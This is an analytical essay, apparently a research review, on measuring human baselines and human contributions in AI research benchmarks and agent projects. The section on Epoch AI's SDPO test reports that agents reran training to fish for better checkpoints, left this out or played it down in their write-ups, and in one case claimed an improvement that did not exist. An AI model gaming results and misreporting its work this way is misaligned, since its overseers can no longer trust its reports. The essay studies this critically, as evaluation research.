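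Human scores are much easier to get for short problems than for reproductions, because a person can take a test of short problems in a day, while a single reproduction can take an expert days or weeks. *PHYBench* (2025), which shares several authors with PRBench, contains 500 problems ranging from high school to Physics Olympiad level. Human experts scored 61.9%, while the best model at the time scored 36.9%.

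### Researchers against agents on machine-learning papers

In OpenAI's *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave agents 20 recent machine-learning papers to replicate without access to the original code. They worked with the papers' authors to write rubrics that divide the replications into 8,316 small requirements. The score is the weighted share of requirements met.

PaperBench recruited eight people who had, or were studying for, a PhD in machine learning at universities such as Berkeley and Cambridge. The scores usually quoted, 41.4% for people and 21.0% for the best agent, cover different papers and different amounts of work.

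| | People | o1 on the same papers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 41.4% | 26.6% | 21.0% |
| Papers | 3 | 3 | 20 |
| Attempts | Best of three | Average of three | Average of three |
| Time | 48 hours | Up to 36 hours | Up to 12 hours |

Comparing the human score of 41.4% with the agent score of 26.6% is fairer, and it reduces the human lead from about 20 percentage points to 15. On the full set, OpenAI's o1 also exceeded the 21.0% agent score, rising from 13.2% to 24.4% in a modified harness that kept it from stopping early.

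Selection also helped the people. Three participants attempted each paper, and after a week Starace and colleagues graded their work and let only the best one continue. As a rough illustration, if people's scores on a paper had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of three would beat the average by about 8 points, more than half of the 15-point lead. Participants also worked on the papers they felt most confident about.

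The result depended heavily on time. The agent, o1, led at first but improved little after the first hour, and people overtook it only after 24 hours. At 12 hours, the limit in the main test, the agent was still ahead. The 48 hours included time when experiments ran unattended, and participants spread their work over up to four weeks, so they could think about a problem between sessions.

In other respects, Starace and colleagues matched the conditions well. People and agents got nearly the same instructions and the same clarifications from the papers' authors, and most participants used the same type of graphics processor as the agents.

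The participants could use AI assistants, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the paper's "human baseline" measures people with optional AI help, as does the experts' score in Workspace-Bench. Starace and colleagues don't report who used assistants or for what. The assistants of early 2025 probably contributed much less than today's agents would, but we still can't infer from the 41.4% what the researchers would have achieved alone.

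### Agents against more recent human standards

The models tested in PaperBench are now very old, and agents have since passed some human baselines. In CORE-Bench, the agent gets a paper's code and has to reproduce its results. Princeton HAL declares the benchmark solved on its *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, after a run by Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. This task is easier than PaperBench's because the code is already written.

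*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) makes a more demanding comparison. It tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model passes its plans to a fixed coding agent, which writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back. Sherburn, who also worked on PaperBench, recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

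Opus 5.5 beat this baseline with a "compute multiplier" of 2.3, meaning it reached the experts' score with less than half the computing power. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

Using the best attempt rather than the average sets a higher bar for the model. However, the baseline may not be human work alone. If the experts also gave their plans to the coding agent, as a like-for-like comparison would require, their score comes from people directing an agent. That would still be a good way to compare human and model judgement, since both sides would have the same coder, but it wouldn't show what an expert can do without AI.

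Agents look weaker when the human standard is finished work that an employer would accept. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### A published discovery as the yardstick

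Epoch AI has also tried using a human discovery as the reference. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently published. In SDPO, a language model reviews its own attempt alongside feedback, such as an error message, and training moves it towards what it would now do differently.

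Each agent had 3,000 GPU hours, no internet access, and a strong existing method to improve on. Owen and Bye scored the agents by the percentage of SDPO's improvement over that method that each one achieved. In a hypothetical case where the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, an agent that scored 51.5 would get 15%.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 15%. On a generous reading it reached 35%, but its method slowed training considerably. The figure fell when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training time and excluded gains outside the scope of the task. Even the remaining improvement seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported an improvement, but its method didn't produce one.

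Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only briefly in its final write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Someone who relied on the agents' own reports would have thought the agents were much closer to the human result than they were.

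Owen and Bye's test measures whether agents can match a known human success on demand, and in this case they couldn't. Sol's score of 15% doesn't mean that it is 15% as good as a human researcher. The inventors of SDPO chose their own problem rather than being assigned it, and their method became the standard for comparison because it worked. Many research teams given the same assignment and computing budget would probably find nothing comparable, and some would score zero. Owen and Bye would need to give the assignment to several teams to find out how a typical one does.

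This also makes the result compatible with TasteVal. TasteVal sets the research problem, has another agent do the coding, and gives the experts the same task. In Epoch AI's test, the agent has to find the idea, build it and judge whether it worked, and its method has to be good enough to publish. The leading models also differ, since Owen and Bye didn't report a result for Opus 5.5.

### When the model already knows the answer

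Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, came out before Owen and Bye had finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra got the highest score of any model, with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its account of the work, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several disappointing experiments.

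Astra's success is therefore weak evidence of an ability to invent methods, since it may only have remembered one. The failures are more informative, because neither model matched the published result despite knowing about the method, and Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So these agents had trouble carrying out the idea as well as finding it. A supervising researcher might help with either problem, but would need to do quite different things for each.

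Sol may not have been new to SDPO either. The SDPO paper appeared in January 2026, and Sol's training cutoff was 16 February, according to Jozefiak's *How Stale Is Your AI?*, a list compiled from AI companies' documentation. The training data may still not include the paper, and Owen and Bye treat Sol as not having seen it. If Sol had seen it, its 15% would be even less impressive, so their conclusion would stand.

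The timing shows how quickly this kind of reference goes out of date. A published method is a fair test of discovery only for models that weren't trained on it, and newer models, which may have seen the method in training, soon replace them. Sherburn partly avoids this problem by keeping the TasteVal tasks private, so outsiders can't check the tasks or repeat the expert baseline.

### Certifying that people worked alone

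Contamination can also affect the human side of a comparison. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared how long agent-written and human-written code lasts before someone changes it. They tracked 854,139 lines of code that entered 215 open-source projects through 2,802 accepted pull requests (proposed changes).

They call the code "agent-attributed" because the labels come from information attached to each pull request, not from knowledge of who wrote it. An agent that opens a pull request usually leaves a trace, but a developer who has an assistant write a function and submits it under their own name may not, and the code then counts as human. This is probably common. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 76% of developers used or planned to use AI tools.

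Hidden AI use in the human group makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose people change 20% of human-written lines within a year and 30% of agent-written lines. If AI actually wrote 40% of the supposedly human lines, and those lines are changed as often as the agents' lines, the human group's rate rises to 24% and the apparent gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Rahman and colleagues found no difference within projects between human code and code from Devin, an autonomous agent. That may mean that Devin's code lasts as well as human code, or that AI wrote some of the code counted as human.

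If people in a benchmark's human baseline secretly used AI and it improved their work, agents would look further behind unaided people than they are. Openly used AI may have had this effect in Workspace-Bench. Secret use would also make the benefit of giving people AI look too small, because some of the people supposedly working without it would have used it.

Researchers can watch participants during a short exam, but not during 48 hours of work spread over four weeks. They could provide locked-down computers without AI tools, though participants would still have their phones. Banning AI may also distort the result as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. Someone who has written code with an agent for a year may be slower without one than before they started using it, so a test without AI would measure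 them in conditions they no longer work in.

Using older work avoids hidden AI use, but current models have probably trained on it if it was published, as with a physics paper from 2015. A 2026 paper may be new to a model, but an agent may have helped produce it. Unpublished research from before AI assistants became common would avoid both problems, although nobody can produce any more of it. Some probably exists, since only 18 of the 56 FrontierPhysics tasks come from research that the contributors have published.

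## How the human share can be recorded and measured

In six projects from 2026, people directed or helped AI agents, but none of the projects recorded everything needed to measure the human contribution. In the table, "agent alone" means autonomous runs on the same work.

| Project | Human's role | Could the human see the answer? | Equal budget? | People and runs | Published record of the help | Agent alone |
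|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider-Bench | Chose the steps and settled questions of physics | Yes, unlike the autonomous agents | Human's time not reported | "A domain expert", ten tasks | None listed | Three runs per task |
| SHARP | Approved the plan and reviewed work at checkpoints | Yes, as could the agent | No comparison | One task, three runs | Message counts and the opening prompt | None |
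| CLAX-PT | Stepped in when the agent was stuck | Yes, as could the agent | No comparison | One physicist, one project | A table of 15 issues, without transcripts | None |
| Workspace-Bench | Did the tasks, using agents if they liked | No | Human's time not reported | 20 experts, 100 tasks | None | Many agents, but the experts' own agents are unnamed |
| ParetoRSI-Gym | Chose the training data | Not reported | Same limits on data, human's time not reported | Number of people not reported, three base models | Scores only | Three main agents |
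| AutoBenchmark | Gave advice once during a run | No fixed answer | Same starting point | One split run | Content of the advice | One copy of the run |

AutoBenchmark's split run comes closest to having both a record of the human help and a matching run without it, but it happened only once.

### Counting interventions

A count of interventions is more useful if it separates help that an agent needs once from help that it needs every time. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in a materials-science project that lasted several weeks. The agents studied copper-zinc alloys, which industry uses to make methanol, to find out whether molecules that form during the reaction draw zinc to the surface or push it deeper. Agents planned the research, ran quantum-mechanical simulations, checked each other's work and wrote the paper.

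People could send guidance and approve or reject proposals. They could not edit files or steer the agents off the record, so every intervention went into the log. The agents made 13,679 tool calls, and people intervened 16 times.

| Type of intervention | Number | Example | When needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | 1 | The research question | Every project |
| Local correction | 3 | Which processors to use for simulations of different sizes | Once |
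| Method constraint | 1 | Which results to discard as unphysical | Once |
| Goal steering | 2 | Widening the question to include different crystal faces | Every project |
| Approval at a decision point | 9 | Which proposal to pursue | Every project |

Each of the four technical fixes became a "skill", a written procedure that agents can reuse, and the same problem did not come back. Fei and colleagues therefore split the 16 interventions into 4 that were needed only once and 12 that each new project would need. If nine more projects reused the skills and needed no new fixes, the average would fall from 16 interventions per project to 12.4.

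This distinction would help with supervised baselines, because researchers could write the one-time help into an autonomous agent's instructions. If the agent then matched the supervised result, it would not need the expert present, though it would still depend on the expert's written advice. However, the prediction about future projects is based on one project on one alloy, and a different material might need different fixes.

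One-time help can also be very important. The method constraint required the agents to discard any comparison in which a molecule changed zinc's preference for the surface by more than 0.5 electronvolts, because the surface had probably rearranged. This removed 8 of 25 comparisons. The main finding, that most of the molecules push zinc deeper, rests on 14 of the remaining 17. A later set of calculations includes a change of 0.65 electronvolts, which the rule would apparently have excluded, so the agents may not have applied it consistently.

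The paper is also inconsistent about who did what. One simulation kept restarting without making progress. The main text credits the system with finding the fault and writing a rule to prevent it, but the list of interventions counts the fix as a human correction, and an appendix calls it "a one-time human diagnosis". The paper also describes the change in the research question both as human steering and as the system's own response to evidence. CLAX-PT had similar disputed rows and its transcripts were gone, but in this case the log should show who acted first. To avoid the problem, each entry could record separately who noticed the fault, who proposed the remedy and who approved it.

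The count of 16 leaves out human work before and after the run. Experts' knowledge went into the skills the agents started with, and domain experts verified the main claims at the end. The count also gives every approval the same weight. One approval moved computing time to a set of simulations that overturned what would have been the paper's central claim. The human may have made the decision that saved the paper, or may have contributed very little, because an auditing agent had already spotted the flaw.

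### Tracing who set the goals

Researchers can also have a language model read the whole conversation and trace where each idea came from. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a system called CoTrace to do this. It works in four stages:

1. A model identifies what the conversation is meant to produce and splits each message into small actions. It labels each action as shaping the goal, carrying out work, or neither.
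2. For each intended product, it lists the requirements, which are conditions that the result either meets or doesn't. It records who created, revised or deleted each one.
3. It judges whether each potentially relevant action influenced a requirement directly, indirectly or not at all, and scores the influence from 1 to 5.
4. The software adds up the scores for each speaker and role.

Suppose an assistant helping someone plan a day in New York asks whether they want a break, and they reply that the plan must include a rest stop after lunch. If the question scores 2 for indirect influence and the reply scores 5 for direct influence, the person gets 5/7, or 71%, of the credit for shaping that requirement.

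Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Across the four kinds of task, people did 75–89% of the goal shaping, while models did 96–99% of the execution. Models contributed more to detailed requirements than to overall goals.

To validate the method, one author checked samples from 37 conversations and judged 96.6% of the extracted goals, 92.2% of the requirements and 95.1% of the influence labels to be correct. These figures measure how often CoTrace was right about what it found, but not how much it missed. Ten people also reviewed analyses of their own conversations, and their average agreement with each part was above 4 out of 5.

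The errors were partly systematic. Of the nine wrong influence labels, six credited the wrong speaker. In some of these, the user gave a broad goal and the model worked out the specific requirement, but CoTrace mainly credited the user. Kim and colleagues tested robustness by adding random errors to up to 30% of the labels. Three of their four main findings held in every trial, and the fourth held in at least 86%. But random errors partly cancel out, whereas a consistent tendency to credit the user would not.

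The results also depend on which model acts as judge. When GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet separately extracted requirements, the actions they linked to matching requirements overlapped by 70% on average. Given the same requirements, they ranked conversations similarly by how much the user had shaped them, with a correlation of 0.84. A small Llama model agreed much less with GPT-5.2, with an overlap of 28% and a correlation of 0.63.

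CoTrace would need changes before it could measure a physicist's contribution. Its instructions exclude advice and implementation methods from the list of requirements. CoTrace therefore might not count a physicist's suggestion to use a more precise cross section, even if the suggestion corrected every bin, but might count it if the physicist wrote that the agent must use that cross section.

Like SHARP's message counts, it also misses judgement that people don't express in a message. One participant, who had started from the assistant's suggestions and picked the best ones, complained that the tool "doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items".

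A participant's share of goal shaping also does not measure their share of the success. In simulated collaborations, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.002) between the number of requirements created and the quality of the result. The human share also depends partly on how the software makes people and agents communicate. Assistants contributed directly to 24.5% of requirements when they could act without comment, and to 42.9% when they had to send a message before using a tool.

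CoTrace is probably most useful for checking people's memories. After seeing its analysis, participants lowered their ratings of their own contribution to the execution by an average of 1.8 points on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the displayed numbers may have influenced some of this change. The result is still a reason to be careful with records such as CLAX-PT's, which rely partly on the supervisor's memory.

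### Removing one intervention

Neither a count nor a trace can show what the agent would have done without the help. To find out, researchers can replay the run from a state saved just before a human message, much as AutoBenchmark's split run did, but use several copies and give the message to only half of them. The difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the message's effect.

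Several copies are necessary because the same agent can get very different results from the same starting point. In the robotics survey *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate that reliably distinguishing success rates of 60% and 70% takes about 356 independent trials per system. The same formula gives about 10 per group for success rates of 20% and 80%. Replay can therefore identify a decisive intervention with relatively few runs, but measuring every small correction would take far too many.

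The saved state has to include the files, the conversation and any simulations still running. Researchers also need access to the same model, which the developer may have withdrawn by then. These are good reasons to run the test soon after the original project.

If removing a human message sends the agent in a different direction, the physicist's later messages may no longer make sense. Researchers could let the runs with and without the message continue without further help, which measures the message's effect on an otherwise autonomous run. Or the physicist could keep supervising both groups, which measures whether the message mattered when further help was available. The second effect could be much smaller, because a physicist who forgot to mention a unit conversion might mention it an hour later.

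Removing interventions one at a time can also give a misleading total. In Trainee-Bench's advertising task, GPT-4o scores 0.69 higher with both the customer figures and the knapsack hint than with neither. Removing only the customer figures lowers the score by 0.15, and removing only the knapsack hint lowers it by 0.38, which adds up to 0.53. In an extreme case, if either of two messages would have been enough to fix a problem, removing just one would have no effect, and both would wrongly appear useless.

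### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a rule for dividing a joint result. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, works out how much each adds on joining, and averages this over every possible order. For one human and one agent there are only two orders, so the formula is:

human's share = ½ × [score of human alone − score of nobody] + ½ × [score of both − score of agent alone]

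The agent's share is calculated the same way, with the human and agent swapped. CentaurEval reports every score the formula needs except that of an empty submission. If an empty submission scores 0, the human's share is half the sum of 18.89 (the developers' score alone) and 30.44 (what they added to the AI's score), or 24.7 points. The agent's share is half the sum of 0.67 (the AI's score alone) and 12.22 (what it added to the developers' score), or 6.4 points. Unlike the differences between conditions, these shares add up to the joint score.

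Calculating the physicist's share for Collider-Bench requires the pass rate of a physicist working alone, which nobody measured. Based on its mean errors, Opus 4.7 alone passed two of the ten tasks, a rate of 0.2, and the physicist and agent together passed all ten, a rate of 1. An empty submission passes none. The physicist's share is therefore half the sum of the physicist-alone rate and 0.8.

| Pass rate of physicist alone | Physicist's share | Agent's share |
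|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

None of these rows is an estimate of the physicist's real share, because the supervised and autonomous runs had unequal conditions and the pass threshold guaranteed the supervised pair a perfect score. The calculation shows only how much the share depends on the missing condition, a physicist working without an agent. The time limit alone might determine which row applies. A physicist working alone might complete none of the ten tasks in 2.5 hours each but all of them in a few months. The same physicist's share would then be 0.4 under the first limit and 0.9 under the second.

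Access to the answer also affects the physicist's share. Opus 4.7 would have passed seven tasks alone if its totals had been correct. If feedback about the totals had let it do so, the three possible shares for the physicist would fall to 0.15, 0.45 and 0.65. Researchers could treat access to the answer as a third contributor, but they would then need scores for eight combinations of contributors. Collider-Bench tested two of these, apart from the empty submission.

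Averaging the orders equally is also a convention, and it doesn't suit every purpose. A laboratory deciding whether to let agents work unsupervised wants to know how much it would lose without the physicist, which is the 0.8 difference between the supervised and autonomous pass rates if the comparison is fair. The Shapley value is better for dividing credit after the work is done. Even then, people may disagree about how to act on the result. When Kim and colleagues gave two graders the same analysis of a student's AI use, one changed the student's mark to 0 and the other left it at 100.

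### What a label should include

Published guidance already covers much of what readers need to know about a supervised baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state how many people took a test, how they were recruited and what conditions they worked under. It also asks developers to justify their choice of human score if it is neither an average nor the same kind of statistic as the model's. For example, PaperBench would have to justify comparing the best of three people with an agent's average.

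Reports often leave out these details. In the audit by Kang and colleagues, 47 of the 49 reports with a human baseline gave a numerical score. Only one gave the screen resolution, even though the tests involved looking at images.

Robotics has a useful rule for deciding what counts as autonomous. If a robot fails to pick up a mug, gets help from an operator, and then finishes the task alone, Gao and colleagues count the run as assisted. They want assisted successes reported separately and retries recorded, since a 90% success rate with retries is different from 90% on the first attempt.

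Another robotics survey, also called *Physical AI* (2026), likewise recommends keeping autonomous and assisted runs separate. It cites RoboVQA, an earlier robotics project that considered both cognitive and physical interventions. The same distinction should apply to software agents. A physicist who tells the agent which cross section to use has assisted it, even if the agent wrote every line of code.

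It is less clear whether a run counts as assisted when a person only approves the agent's plans. If the person approves a plan without changing it, the agent does what it would have done anyway. But the person could have rejected the plan, so only runs that pass a human check continue. It would be safest to call these runs assisted too, and to report how many proposals the person approved, changed and rejected.

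A label for a supervised baseline could therefore include:

- **Status:** autonomous, assisted or human-only.
- **System:** the model, version and harness.
- **People:** how many took part, their expertise, how researchers recruited them, and whether they had worked on the task before.
- **Access to the answer:** what the people and the agent could each see, and when.
- **Effort:** human hours, computing time and the number of attempts on each side.
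- **Interventions:** the number and type, with a link to the log.

Guidance on human baselines and robots doesn't cover everything needed to record the human share. The record needs a separate entry for access to the answer, which may explain much of the gap between the physicist-supervised baseline and the autonomous agents in Collider-Bench. Only Faroughy and colleagues could supply the number of people, hours and interventions for that baseline.

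Gao and colleagues point out that a system may receive fewer interventions simply because people are letting it fail more often. Labels should therefore give the success rate alongside the number of interventions.

### Whether this would cost too much

Recording a supervised session in full would take little extra work. Collider-Bench already saves every command and output from its autonomous runs and could do the same for supervised ones. Keeping a copy of the transcripts, which CLAX-PT lacked, is also easy. Repeated expert runs are harder to add, and researchers could reasonably object that they are too much work for a benchmark that already took months to build.

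Automatic labelling also takes fairly few tokens. CoTrace uses about 34,000 per conversation, less than a tenth of what Opus 4.7 used on an average Collider-Bench task. However, the conversations had no more than about 60 messages, and a long research project would take many more tokens to analyse.

The resources needed for replay depend on the project. Twenty complete runs of Opus 4.7 on a Collider-Bench task would cost about $284 in model fees, and copies that start halfway through should cost less. Twenty complete copies of the copper and zinc project would take about 19,000 hours of GPU time, so researchers would have to pick one important decision and replay only the part that followed. A substitute that takes less computation is to have the agent write down its next step before it sees the human's message. If the agent was already about to do what the human asked, the message probably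 added little. Gao and colleagues recommend something similar for robots, logging both the action the robot proposed and the one the operator carried out.

Publishing the logs of supervised sessions on Collider-Bench would reveal the reference values and a working solution, which future models might learn in training. The researchers could publish the labels and counts for every task, release full transcripts only for tasks they have retired, and let an outside reviewer inspect the rest.

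Expert time is the main expense in repeating tasks, but researchers don't have to repeat all of them. TasteVal and PaperBench limited this expense by using a small set of tasks, each attempted by more than one person. For Collider-Bench, a second physicist could begin with the task that set the pass threshold. A third could try a few tasks without an agent, which would give a first estimate of the missing unaided pass rate.
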